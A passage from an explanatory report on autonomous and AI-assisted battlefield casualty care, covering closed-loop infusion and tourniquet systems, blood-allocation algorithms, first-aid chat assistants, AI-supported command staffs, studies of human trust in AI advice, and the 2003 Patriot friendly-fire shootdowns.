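Replacing blood does little good if the patient is still losing it. In *Supervisory Algorithm for Autonomous Hemodynamic Management Systems*, Snider, Vega and colleagues (2022) linked an earlier version of the adaptive controller to a self-tightening tourniquet. A supervisory program decides which of the two should run.

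Someone has to fit the equipment and start the program, which assumes that the patient has a bleeding limb and is going into shock. The program runs the tourniquet until the bleeding stops, then the pump until the patient's blood pressure reaches its target. It then checks the tourniquet's air pressure and the patient's blood pressure every 15 seconds. It tightens the tourniquet again if the air pressure falls by more than a third or starts to pulse, and restarts the pump if the blood pressure falls below 85 mmHg.

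These tests used a loop of water-filled tubing with a silicone arm in place of a patient. The researchers ran five scenarios three times each. In some, they loosened the tourniquet by hand, as carrying a casualty over rough ground might do. The system detected the new bleeding and began to tighten the tourniquet within 30 seconds. A medic with 39 other patients could easily take much longer to notice.

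Internal bleeding was a bigger problem. The researchers simulated it by draining 240 mL a minute from the loop. The pump brought the pressure back up, but a tourniquet cannot reach a wound inside the chest or abdomen, so the system was only replacing the fluid that kept leaking out. At that rate, a litre of blood lasts about four minutes.

The fluid could run out faster than that. When the pressure takes twice as long to rise as it should, the controller treats this as a sign of bleeding and runs the pump at full speed. In bench testing that was 1,200 mL a minute, which would empty a litre in 50 seconds. The later pig study capped the flow at 250 mL a minute. The controller also warns the user about the suspected bleeding, but the warning helps only if someone is there who can act on it.

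In two of three runs with a slower leak of 120 mL a minute, the controller had difficulty detecting the loss until near the end. An adult has roughly five litres of blood, so even this slower bleed would drain all of it in about 40 minutes.

DARPA plans to develop robots that could treat such wounds through its MASH programme (Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage), which is for bleeding inside the torso. This would be much harder than running a pump, since a robot would have to find the damaged vessel and close it. If the robot worked, it would replace a surgeon's skill as well as a medic's time.

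Snider and colleagues also warn about several devices treating the same patient without coordination. A pump might add fluid to raise blood pressure while a ventilator struggles with that fluid's effect on the lungs. A clinician would normally decide which problem matters more. The researchers say it is still unclear what rules a program could use to make that choice.

### Deciding who gets the blood

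Infusion pumps are little help if there isn't enough blood for every patient. In *A reinforcement learning algorithm to optimize resource utilization in combat casualty care*, Subramaniyan, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for a better way to share it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. In this study, the reward rose when a patient's vital signs improved and fell when the program used more blood.

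The US military's current guidelines, known as the Vampire program, recommend a transfusion when a casualty's heart rate is above 100 or systolic pressure (the higher number in a blood pressure reading) is below 100. Medics can apply this rule quickly, but it doesn't account for how much blood is left or how many people need it.

The new method makes a decision every 30 minutes, three times in all. Each time, it predicts how many units of blood each casualty will need over the full 90 minutes, based on their heart rate and systolic pressure, now and at the previous decision, and the units they have already received. It gives priority to those who need one unit, then two, then three, and reserves blood for their later transfusions. Anyone who is predicted to need more than three units gets none, because a patient can receive only three in the time available.

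The researchers created 160 simulated casualties, trained the program on most of them and tested it on groups of 32. The program's advantage over the guidelines was greatest when blood was scarce. With 32 units for 32 casualties, following the guidelines meant giving everyone one unit, which restored only four of them to healthy vital signs. The program's allocation restored 12. A planner who knew exactly what each casualty needed could have restored about 18.

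The program restored 2.3 times as many people as the guidelines did, averaged over different numbers of casualties and units. When blood was plentiful, though, the guidelines restored slightly more people, 25 against 23. An operator who did not know this might keep using the program after a resupply.

The program's plan matched the ideal one for only 58% of patients. Many who needed one unit got two, which wasted blood. More seriously, it assigned no blood to an average of 5.6 casualties in each group of 32, and half of those could have been restored with three units or fewer. Their vital signs were similar to those of the other half, so the program could not easily tell them apart. In effect, it was putting people into the expectant category based on two vital signs and a short history.

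The program's errors are not a decisive argument against it, because a medic might make the same mistake and the guidelines left far more people untreated or undertreated when blood was short. Subramaniyan and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem, which is that restoring a patient is not the same as saving a life. Patients who need only one unit are also the most likely to survive without any, so a program that puts them first could restore more people than the guidelines while saving fewer lives than the totals suggest. The simulation did not model deaths, so it can't show whether this happens. It also assumed that a tourniquet stopped all bleeding except for a few minutes while someone changed it.

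Even with a perfect allocation, somebody has to measure the vital signs, keep count of the blood and hang each bag. If a soldier used a unit reserved for another patient without recording it, the plan for that patient would fail an hour later.

### Advice for soldiers without a medic

Much of that work might fall to soldiers with only basic first-aid training. *AI戰場醫療新突破* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two groups that are building chat assistants for them. The Ukrainian trauma surgeon Roman Kuziv leads the development of one of these assistants, an app called ALICE. The user photographs the wound and answers questions, and the app replies with first-aid instructions based on Tactical Combat Casualty Care. It has separate modes for medics and non-medics, and voice prompts for people whose hands are busy. As of September 2026, Ukrainian medics were testing it in the field to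 find out what needed improving.

ALICE uses Google's Gemini. If it reaches Gemini over the internet, as most such apps do, jamming could cut it off, and using it could give away a soldier's position. FieldCare GPT, from the University of Pittsburgh, avoids both problems because it runs entirely on a laptop. The user types or dictates a description of the injury, and the program gives steps to follow, with links to the military medical documents they come from.

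*On-Premise Artificial Intelligence Decision Support for Prolonged Field Care in Contested Environments* (Tran, 2026) presented the first results in August. Tran, one of the system's inventors, reports that it draws on 29 medical texts and that military stakeholders had asked for a "90% solution". In a pilot test, the system answered 14 questions on injuries such as burns, crush injuries and penetrating wounds. Six expert referees found 95.2% of the answers acceptable on average, which is 80 of 84 judgements if every referee graded every answer. They objected to the wording of two answers and the order in which the system gave its advice.

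The order could matter a lot in first aid, because a soldier who works down a list might treat a burn before a bleeding artery. Fourteen questions are also very few, and the referees judged only the text, not whether a frightened 19-year-old could describe a wound correctly or carry out the instructions. The team has since started a study with 200 questions.

Tran also describes informal trials on two training courses for police and other first responders in California. One included a simulated evacuation from a rural area with no mobile signal. The assistant ran in parallel with the trainees' own work, so nobody had to depend on it. All its answers came within a minute, and none were inappropriate.

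Speed may become a problem with many casualties. The average answer in the pilot took 48 seconds, so asking one question about each of 40 Marines would mean 32 minutes of waiting, not counting the time to describe the wounds. Some of this time is not lost, because a soldier can put pressure on a wound while waiting. But an assistant of this kind is better suited to helping with one badly wounded person than with many.

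Some evidence suggests that chat assistants help people who already have training. In *Conversational AI in tactical combat casualty care* (Páleník, Soták and colleagues, 2025), combat medics set a ventilator in a simulation. With help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, their settings were 79.7% more accurate. The biggest gain was in the volume of air per breath, which is calculated from the patient's ideal body weight. Less experienced medics benefited more. GPT-4o is old by now, so a newer model might do better. The study did not test people who lacked a ventilator or didn't know what one was for.

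Getting people to keep using an assistant is a separate problem. *Building a tactical medical chatbot for conflict and low-resource settings* describes TacMed, a chatbot that gives trauma advice from established protocols. Over 90 days, 503 people exchanged 32,000 messages with it. Use peaked in early July and then declined. Perhaps people had learned what they wanted to know, or perhaps they had lost interest, in which case some of them would be out of practice by the time they had a casualty to treat.

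### Getting the wounded out

Ukrainian units already use small uncrewed ground vehicles, tracked or wheeled, to bring back wounded soldiers. A soldier somewhere safer usually drives the vehicle by remote control, seeing through a camera and steering over a radio or satellite link. This removes the danger to an ambulance crew but still takes up a skilled person's time.

Somebody usually has to load the casualty too. A soldier with a leg wound may be able to crawl onto a low platform, but an unconscious one cannot, so if everyone nearby is hurt, the vehicle may have to leave empty. During the journey, no one is there to tighten a tourniquet or clear a blocked airway. A self-tightening tourniquet and an infusion controller could help, and Johnson's closed-loop platform is partly intended for journeys without a medic. But a device that has worked on an anaesthetised pig in a laboratory may not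 work on a person being jolted across a field.

Capacity is another limit. Suppose a vehicle carries one casualty and needs an hour for the round trip. Moving all 40 Marines would take one vehicle 40 hours and five vehicles eight hours. If an enemy jammed the link or a drone hit the vehicle, the casualty would be stranded alone between the front and the hospital, possibly worse off than before.

More autonomy would reduce the need for drivers and for a steady communications link. In *Building a resilient battlefield medical system for future high-tech warfare*, Ma and Meng (2026) regard navigation without communications or satellite positioning as a key technology for uncrewed medical vehicles. They describe a network that would find new routes by itself after losing a medical post. They concede that the network assumes a minimum of communication, which a jammed battlefield may not have,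 and that the whole design is still theoretical.

### Running a command post with fewer people

A commander's staff is responsible for sending vehicles and blood to the right places. Most armed forces divide their staffs into sections such as personnel, intelligence, operations and supply. A strike on a headquarters can kill many of these officers at once. If software could do some of their work, staffs could be smaller, which would make them harder to find and hit.

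Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compared three designs. All of them use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence:

- In the Networked Staff, each section keeps its job but shrinks to a few people working through an AI agent. Officers review what the agents produce before it reaches the commander. The design is brittle if the links between agents break.
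- In the Relational Staff, teams of agents draw up competing plans within seconds, and the commander chooses among them. It has fewer people than the Networked Staff and depends heavily on how good the commander is.
- In the Adaptive Staff, a small group of officers guides the agents through a continuous cycle of planning, acting and assessing. Results from current operations keep changing the plan.

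The researchers developed the designs with help from three workshops of experienced officers. They tested each design against three operations from Chinese military doctrine: a blockade, a campaign of missile and air strikes, and a landing. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) reports that the Adaptive Staff "outperformed alternatives in each case".

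That is less impressive than it sounds, because three language models (ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) judged how well each design ought to cope, and no real staff used the designs in a campaign. The models agreed with one another, but they were trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts. They may also share a bias towards feedback loops, which sound good in almost any description of an organisation.

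CSIS discloses in a summary of *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* that the Pentagon's AI office supported the study and that Strohmeyer is a director at the company Scale AI. These ties don't make the conclusion wrong. Jensen and Strohmeyer treat the three designs as starting points and call for a long series of experiments.

Military Strategy Magazine questions the assumptions behind such proposals, including that language models are suitable for planning at the higher levels of war and that staffs built on them can handle the art of war as well as its science. Working out how many ambulances a division needs is mostly science, but deciding whether to risk them on a road under drone attack is closer to art, and a commander may have to decide this several times a day.

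None of the three operations in the CSIS study was a medical emergency, although any staff has to plan for casualties. Jensen and Strohmeyer want officers who can check the agents' recommendations and take over when networks fail. But a staff of ten might be too small to do the same work by hand, however well trained they are, though a staff of 100 might manage it slowly.

Geekweek's *"Mariczka" pomoże ukraińskim dowódcom* (2026) describes Mariczka, a Ukrainian military alternative to ChatGPT that analyses the situation at the front and is supposed to cut the time commanders need for decisions to minutes. This is a more modest use of AI than rebuilding the staff around it, because the officers keep their jobs and can ignore the tool's answers.

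### What was in service by late 2026

The table sorts the systems by stage of development. "On trial" covers everything from field tests to computer simulations, so the third column gives the setting.

| System | Stage | Setting so far | What people must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed evacuation vehicles | Fielded | War in Ukraine | Drive remotely, load the casualty |
| ALICE | On trial | Field tests by Ukrainian medics | Photograph the wound, give the care |
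| FieldCare GPT | On trial | Expert review, training courses | Describe the wound, give the care |
| Triage robots with the Bayesian network | On trial | Staged scenes with 20 casualties | Rank and treat the casualties |
| Infusion controllers | On trial | Ten pigs | Stop the bleeding, insert the line |
| Tourniquet and pump under one program | On trial | Laboratory bench | Fit and start the devices |
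| Program for sharing out blood | On trial | 160 simulated casualties | Measure vital signs, give the blood |
| ATRACT drone | Planned (research project ended in April 2026) | No published field results | Treat the casualties |
| Mariczka | Planned (unveiled by July 2026) | Not known | Decide and give orders |
| AI-supported small staffs | Planned | Comparison by language models | Guide and check the agents |
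| MASH robots | Planned | None yet | Depends on the design |

Some of these placements are debatable, and a system can move up quickly when a war creates demand for it, as the evacuation vehicles did in Ukraine. Ma and Meng are more cautious. They call automated triage and uncrewed transport "mid-term" technologies and count only simpler things, such as portable life-support kits, as ready to deploy in the near term. Their ratings are untested judgements, but they fit the evidence fairly well.

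The equipment armed forces are buying now mostly helps people already at the scene treat the wounded. *Marine Corps fast-tracks AI-powered ultrasounds, blood coolers to battlefield* (Seck, 2026) reports that the US Marine Corps is speeding up its purchase of a portable smart ultrasound and a blood refrigerator. Both could keep wounded Marines alive for longer at triage points, but someone has to hold the ultrasound probe and transfuse the blood. *Blood supplies, autonomous systems shape US Army's Indo-Pacific combat care plans* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Theater Medical Command is still experimenting with ways to prolong care in the Pacific, where fast evacuation would be difficult.

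So a corpsman who lost every colleague in late 2026 could not hand the 40 Marines over to machines. The corpsman might have one or two devices that each did part of the job, possibly ones that had only just been trialed. Ma and Meng point out that operators of such equipment need to be competent in both medicine and digital systems.

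## What people do with a system they have not practised with

A corpsman using an unfamiliar device may ignore it when it is right or obey it when it is wrong. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) traces both mistakes to trust that does not match what the system can do. People with too little trust leave a capable system unused and lose time, while those with too much, as in automation bias, rely on a system that is limited or untested.

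Warning operators not to trust a system too much can make them trust it too little. A medic who has heard that the triage app makes errors may reject its good advice along with the bad. To avoid both mistakes, the medic needs to be able to tell good advice from bad.

### Telling good advice from bad

Suppose a device gives yes-or-no answers, such as whether a casualty needs blood. Let a be the share of its answers that are right, c the share of its wrong answers that the operator overrides, and f the share of its right answers that the operator overrides by mistake. The share of casualties who get the right decision is then

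a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

An operator who always obeys gets a. Overriding improves on that only if (1 − a)c is greater than af, which means

c/f > a/(1 − a).

If the device is right 75% of the time, overriding it improves accuracy only if the operator is more than three times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If the device is right 90% of the time, the operator must be more than nine times as likely.

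For 40 Marines, a device that is right 90% of the time gives 36 right answers. If a corpsman who doesn't know its weak points overrides ten answers at random, about nine of those ten were right, and the total falls by eight to 28. A corpsman who knew the weak points might catch three of the four wrong answers and override two right ones by mistake, which makes 37. With a device this accurate, experience therefore adds only one right decision compared with accepting every answer.

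Operators who have never used a device usually don't know how good it is. Team Chiron's triage system was right about severe bleeding only 12 times out of 19. An operator twice as likely to override its wrong answers as its right ones would have been right more often than the system.

Accuracy also depends on the patient's condition. In the pig study of infusion controllers, the blood pressure cuffs gave more poor readings when blood pressure was low. A medic who has seen a cuff misread a patient in shock will feel for a pulse before believing a reassuring number, but a rifleman using the pump for the first time has no reason to doubt it.

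### Haste and overload

Time pressure can make people either more or less likely to follow an AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments with seemingly contradictory results. In one, people saw an AI's prediction at the start of the task, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more willing to accept it.

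Both results make sense if people in a hurry stick with whatever came first. A corpsman who sees the phone's ranking before examining anyone will probably follow it. One who has already started treating a Marine will probably carry on, even if the phone then shows that someone else is bleeding to death. Neither experiment used medical experts, and the tasks included predicting students' performance, so this is only a plausible guess about medics.

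Mastrianni and colleagues describe a third experiment in which people under time pressure who saw the AI's advice before making a decision answered faster than those who saw it afterwards, and about as accurately. Designers would therefore have good reason to show the advice first in a mass-casualty incident, but people also find it hardest to move away from a wrong answer when they see the advice first.

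Automation may not make an overloaded operator feel less overloaded. In a study of aviators by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, a 10% increase in the use of automation was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher, but the aviators' perceived workload did not fall. Their stated trust in automation also did not predict how much they used it, which is a reason for caution about the many experiments that measure trust with a questionnaire.

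### What In the Moment measured

DARPA's In the Moment programme, whose methods the British trial borrowed, relies partly on such ratings. DARPA wants to know whether people delegate more readily to an AI that decides as they would. The programme studies choices that have no single right answer and on which experts disagree.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results for four attributes:

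- Merit focus: how far someone takes a patient's moral responsibility for the situation into account.
- Affiliation focus: how far someone favours patients from their own military unit.
- Personal safety: how far someone puts their own safety first when there is danger.
- Search or stay: how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

The researchers recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Of these, 52 were combat medics, and most of the others were nurses, physician assistants or emergency medical technicians. The results cover 64 participants. The experiment went as follows:

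1. Each participant answered triage dilemmas that revealed their position on the attributes.
2. The researchers chose the AI profiles that were closest to and furthest from the participant's own.
3. The participant saw decisions from an AI tuned to the close profile, an AI tuned to the distant profile and an untuned "baseline" AI.
4. The participant rated their trust in each decision-maker and, in forced choices, picked the one they would rather delegate to.

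Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions matched their own more closely. The correlation was 0.22 when the AI matched on a single attribute and 0.23 when it matched on several. Alignment therefore accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. Yet participants chose the aligned AI over the baseline in 85% of the forced choices.

These results are compatible. Ratings vary for many reasons unrelated to alignment, including how generous a person is with high marks. Someone who gives every decision-maker four out of five can still have a clear favourite when comparing two. But a medic's forced choice between two AIs does not show that they would hand decisions to either if they could keep control.

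The attributes seem to capture something real about how medics behave. McVay and colleagues also put participants into less constrained virtual reality scenes. The participants' earlier answers predicted the order in which they treated casualties there, whom they evacuated, and how they tagged people.

The programme's earlier results were weaker. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe studies of two other attributes, the wish to save as many lives as possible and the wish to favour patients who would have a good quality of life afterwards. They turned each person's answers into a probability distribution, did the same for the AI, and compared the two using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

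JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another. Measured in bits, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In a simplified example, a medic chooses the more survivable of two patients 80% of the time. An AI that does so 70% of the time has a divergence from the medic of about 0.01, and one that does so 20% of the time has a divergence of about 0.28.

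In a trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. Cohn and colleagues thought about 12 questions per attribute were too few, since accurate profiles seemed to need 30 to 50. When they later made the dilemmas clearer by adding injury severity scores, alignment predicted trust for saving lives but not for quality of life. After they rescored the same data by a new method, alignment predicted trust for both.

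Researchers who change the scoring after a disappointing result can find an effect by luck. McVay and colleagues found a similar link with four different attributes, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The effect is probably real but small.

### When the medic turned out to be an AI

The British trial was held in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. The attributes Dstl lists include merit focus, affiliation focus, and concern for the quality and quantity of life. As in the studies that Cohn and colleagues describe, participants judged the AI without knowing what it was. Dstl's March 2026 announcement gives no figures for how many were willing to delegate.

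This keeps people's feelings about machines out of the comparison, but a corpsman holding a phone would know the advice came from software. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which medical staff thought less of colleagues' advice when it was labelled "AI-generated". But the evidence is mixed. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which people preferred humans for life-and-death decisions and another in which they were more willing to delegate to an AI.

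Dstl hopes that more confidence in delegating to AI would let medics triage and treat larger groups faster. That would save lives if the AI's decisions were good, but neither the British nor the American experiments tested this. When a dilemma has no right answer, nobody can be wrong to rely on the AI, and a medic who favours their own unit may prefer an AI with the same bias. The casualties were simulated, so good decisions could not help them. The researchers also did not compare people who had used the AI for weeks with people new to it, which would have shown what practice changes.

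However, the study's design suggests one problem for unpractised users. Participants could recognise an AI that shared their priorities only because they had seen some of its decisions, and a corpsman who first opens a triage app during an attack will not have seen any.

### When a quarter of the advice is wrong

Mastrianni and colleagues came closer to testing correct reliance by deliberately having their AI make mistakes. They recruited 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians from six American hospital systems. Each clinician worked through 12 cases based on real injured children and decided, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Most of the cases were difficult because the researchers had picked ones that a risk model rated as borderline.

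Each case came as a spoken report averaging 91 seconds, and the clinicians had only 30 seconds after it ended. In three cases they had no AI support. In three, a display organised the patient's information as it arrived. In the other six, the display also gave two recommendations at the end, one on blood and one on surgery. Three of the 12 recommendations each clinician received were wrong. The clinicians had one practice case. They knew the system could make mistakes but not how often.

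Participants made better decisions with the AI's recommendations than with no AI support. Their odds of answering correctly were 1.8 times as high, and their accuracy rose from about 55% to between 64% and 68%, depending on when they answered. They took no longer to decide. The display without recommendations did not improve decisions significantly, but the experiment also found no clear difference between the two displays.

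The table gives the results for each recommendation, leaving out one clinician who had technical trouble.

| Outcome | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Clinician saw it and gave the right answer | 132 | 36 |
| Clinician saw it and gave the wrong answer | 69 | 34 |
| Time ran out | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 306 | 102 |

The clinicians' answers matched the bad advice in 34 of the 71 cases in which they saw it, but in 26 of those 34 they had already chosen the wrong answer and kept it. In two cases they switched from right to wrong, and in the other six they chose a wrong answer after seeing the advice. The bad advice can therefore account for at most eight of the errors.

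Ignoring good advice was much more common. Clinicians kept their wrong answer in 51 of the 66 cases where they had already chosen one when the correct recommendation appeared. In a third of all cases, they had moved on before the recommendation appeared. This fits the idea that people in a hurry stick with whatever came first, which here was their own judgement.

Twelve clinicians said they ignored the recommendations. Some thought the advice lacked nuance, and others did not trust it because they knew nothing about how the system had learned. A senior surgeon trusted colleagues because he or she knew how they had trained, but did not have the same confidence in the AI. A surgical resident had the opposite worry, saying "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says".

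These clinicians were new to the system but had all trained in trauma care, so they could form their own view of each child. A soldier with only basic first-aid training may not be able to. Mastrianni and colleagues suspect that experts rely less on such systems than other people do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that skilled people underuse an unfamiliar AI, but it tells us little about whether unskilled people would resist a bad one.

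### Agreement and explanations

Smith and colleagues recruited 263 civilians with no medical or triage training, 218 of them through Reddit and the rest through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. The participants made choices in four written triage scenarios, then saw an AI's choices in similar scenarios and rated how much they trusted it. The AI's choices sometimes matched theirs and sometimes were the opposite. One group saw the AI's explanations automatically, another had to press a button to see them, and a third got none.

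Participants were more likely to trust the AI when it had made the same choice as they had, with 1.87 times the odds of a higher trust rating (p = 0.02). The odds were 0.64 times as great when there was no explanation as when participants could open one with a button, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Showing the explanation automatically instead of behind a button made almost no difference.

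Trusting an adviser who agrees with you is sensible if you know the subject. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a medic 70%, and they make mistakes independently on a question with two possible answers. The AI is right about 95% of the time when they agree and about 79% when they disagree. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but the AI is still more likely than the medic to be right.

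If the medic is replaced by someone who is only guessing, the AI is right 90% of the time whether or not it agrees with the guess, so agreement doesn't indicate whether the AI is right. An untrained person who trusts the AI more when it agrees with their guess will follow the guess when the two disagree, and so make many more mistakes.

Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when people already agree with the AI. That may be true, but their test for a combined effect of explanation and agreement found no significant result. They also measured trust but not whether it was deserved. A fluent explanation of a bad decision could well make matters worse for someone who can't judge it. Mastrianni and colleagues note that explanations have reduced over-reliance in some studies and increased it in others.

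### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. This is one of the best-documented cases of people obeying an automated system in a real emergency. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a first-hand account by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s and led the Army laboratory's study of what went wrong.

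In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if a person authorises the shot; in automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and Hawley concluded in early studies that the automatic mode's rules were too brittle for that. When the Army first deployed Patriot, it advised against using the automatic mode.

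That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which moved too fast for people to manage each shot. The apparent success made the Army overconfident. According to Hawley, the Army then gave crews less training and assigned less experienced people to them. He warned about this in a 1992 paper, but his warning had no effect.

The first shootdown came early on 23 March 2003, local time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF's inquiry found:

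1. A Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. Its identification system, which answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly, had a fault that the crew did not know about.
2. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world and not just the ones Iraq had.
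3. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The crew sent the identification signal and got no reply. They had not loaded the codes for one of the backup ways of identifying aircraft.
4. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they had a poor picture of what else was in the sky.
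5. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The missile killed both men in the Tornado.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered general threats but not how to spot false alarms.

The crew may have had even less time than the inquiry reported. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at under ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but either would leave little time to question what was on the screen.

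US Central Command's investigators found no negligence. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, they concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. This is more worrying than negligence would have been, because another crew with the same training would probably have done the same.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch, so they kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which kept them from firing. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) reports that a second battery then seemed to detect the same missile, and that the operators at both batteries and the command centre became "increasingly confident"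 that it was real.

According to Hawley's 2017 account, the officer directing the batteries then ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so readying the launchers caused one to fire. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. In Newdick's simpler version, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

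If Hawley is right, the human check failed in the second shootdown because the officer did not know or did not remember how standby worked with the automatic mode. The commanders had already learned to doubt the system and had added the check, so this was not a case of blind trust. The procedure was less than two weeks old, and its first serious test was in combat.

### What the investigations found

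Patriot also did the job the Army bought it for. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reports that crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. At least eight of these engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Crews who refused to trust the system could have let those missiles through.

Even so, two of the 11 engagements by US crews were against friendly aircraft. The board notes that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, so a crew could watch friendly aircraft for weeks without seeing a serious error. But the chance that an alarm was false was far higher than one in 20,000, and someone who has only seen the system work routinely easily underestimates it.

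The Army could have told its crews that Patriot could confuse one kind of target with another. Hawley's 2007 report describes a series of operational tests in which this had happened, but the information never reached the crews' training. The Army's own inquiry criticised that training for relying on "rote drills" and thought the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft.

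The Ministry of Defence describes the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained. These crews had practised operating Patriot, but they had not practised questioning its output. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect "fully automated", even when someone is sitting at the controls. A corpsman who has never used a triage app would be in a weaker position than these crews.

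Hawley had warned the Army years earlier and has an obvious interest in being proved right. But the RAF's inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about the training and the crews' trust in the system. Both also blamed other causes, such as poor communications and the failure of the identification equipment, which better training could not have fixed.

People make such mistakes without automation too, so taking the machine out of the decision would not have made friendly aircraft safe. Newdick recounts how two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The pilots had flown past to look at the aircraft and mistook them for Iraqi helicopters.

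Within a few weeks, Patriot went from being trusted too much to being trusted too little. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so in Hawley's view the order made Patriot effectively unusable. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the order did no harm.

### Whether good design can replace practice

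Engineers might argue that anyone can use a well-designed system without practice if it is reliable and its instructions are clear. Konaev and colleagues found that US defence researchers had put more effort into building trustworthy features into machines than into studying how people come to trust them.

Automated external defibrillators, the devices on the walls of airports and offices, are the best evidence for this view. Bystanders with no training have saved lives with them. The user switches the device on and sticks two pads to the chest of someone who has collapsed, following pictures and spoken instructions. The device then measures the heart's electrical rhythm. If a shock could help, it charges and prompts the user to stand clear and press a button. Some models give the shock automatically.

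This works partly because the defibrillator only has to determine whether one patient needs a shock, and it directly measures the heart rhythm on which that depends. The user does not need to judge the result. If someone puts the pads on a person who has only fainted, the device will almost always detect a normal rhythm and withhold the shock. If the person's heart has stopped pumping, doing nothing is usually fatal, so the user has little to lose by trying.

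Using a defibrillator is also physically simple. Anyone can stick on a pad, whereas even medics find it hard to put a line into the vein of a patient in shock. If the defibrillator does not work, the bystander can continue chest compressions, with advice from the emergency operator over the phone, until an ambulance arrives.

The table compares these features with two of the systems that might help the corpsman.

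| Feature | Defibrillator | Infusion controller | Triage ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | One | One | 40 |
| User's task | Attach two pads, press a button | Stop the bleeding, insert a line | Treat people in the order shown |
| Likely harm from an error | Small, because the device withholds needless shocks | Wasted blood, or too much fluid | A more urgent patient waits |
| What the user can do if it fails | Chest compressions | Adjust the flow by hand | Sort people by eye |

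An infusion controller could come fairly close to a defibrillator if another device put in the line and a reliable sensor replaced the cuff, though it would still need some way to deal with internal bleeding. Patriot was much less like a defibrillator because its crews had to judge whether the answer on the screen was right, and a mistake in either direction could kill people.

Good design is better at preventing people from misusing a system than at getting them to use it. Many bystanders never fetch a defibrillator because they don't know where it is or are afraid of doing harm, and clear instructions can't help someone who hasn't opened the box. A corpsman might leave a new triage app closed for similar reasons and go straight to the nearest Marine who is screaming.

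A triage ranking is the hardest of these systems to make safe for a beginner, because it cannot block a harmful mistake the way a defibrillator withholds an unneeded shock. With one corpsman and 40 Marines, moving anyone up the list moves someone else down. If the app puts a Marine with a broken arm ahead of one who is bleeding internally, the corpsman will find a real injury to treat and no obvious sign that the ranking is wrong.

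## How the human alternative is lost before the emergency

A drone strike can leave a unit without medics in minutes. An armed force or a hospital can also lose its human alternative over years of peace, without anyone deciding to give it up.

### How lock-in builds up

Suppose an army's hospitals start using infusion controllers for every patient who needs fluid, and the controllers work well. The following steps might then take ten years:

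1. Medics rarely adjust a drip by hand any more, so they get worse at it.
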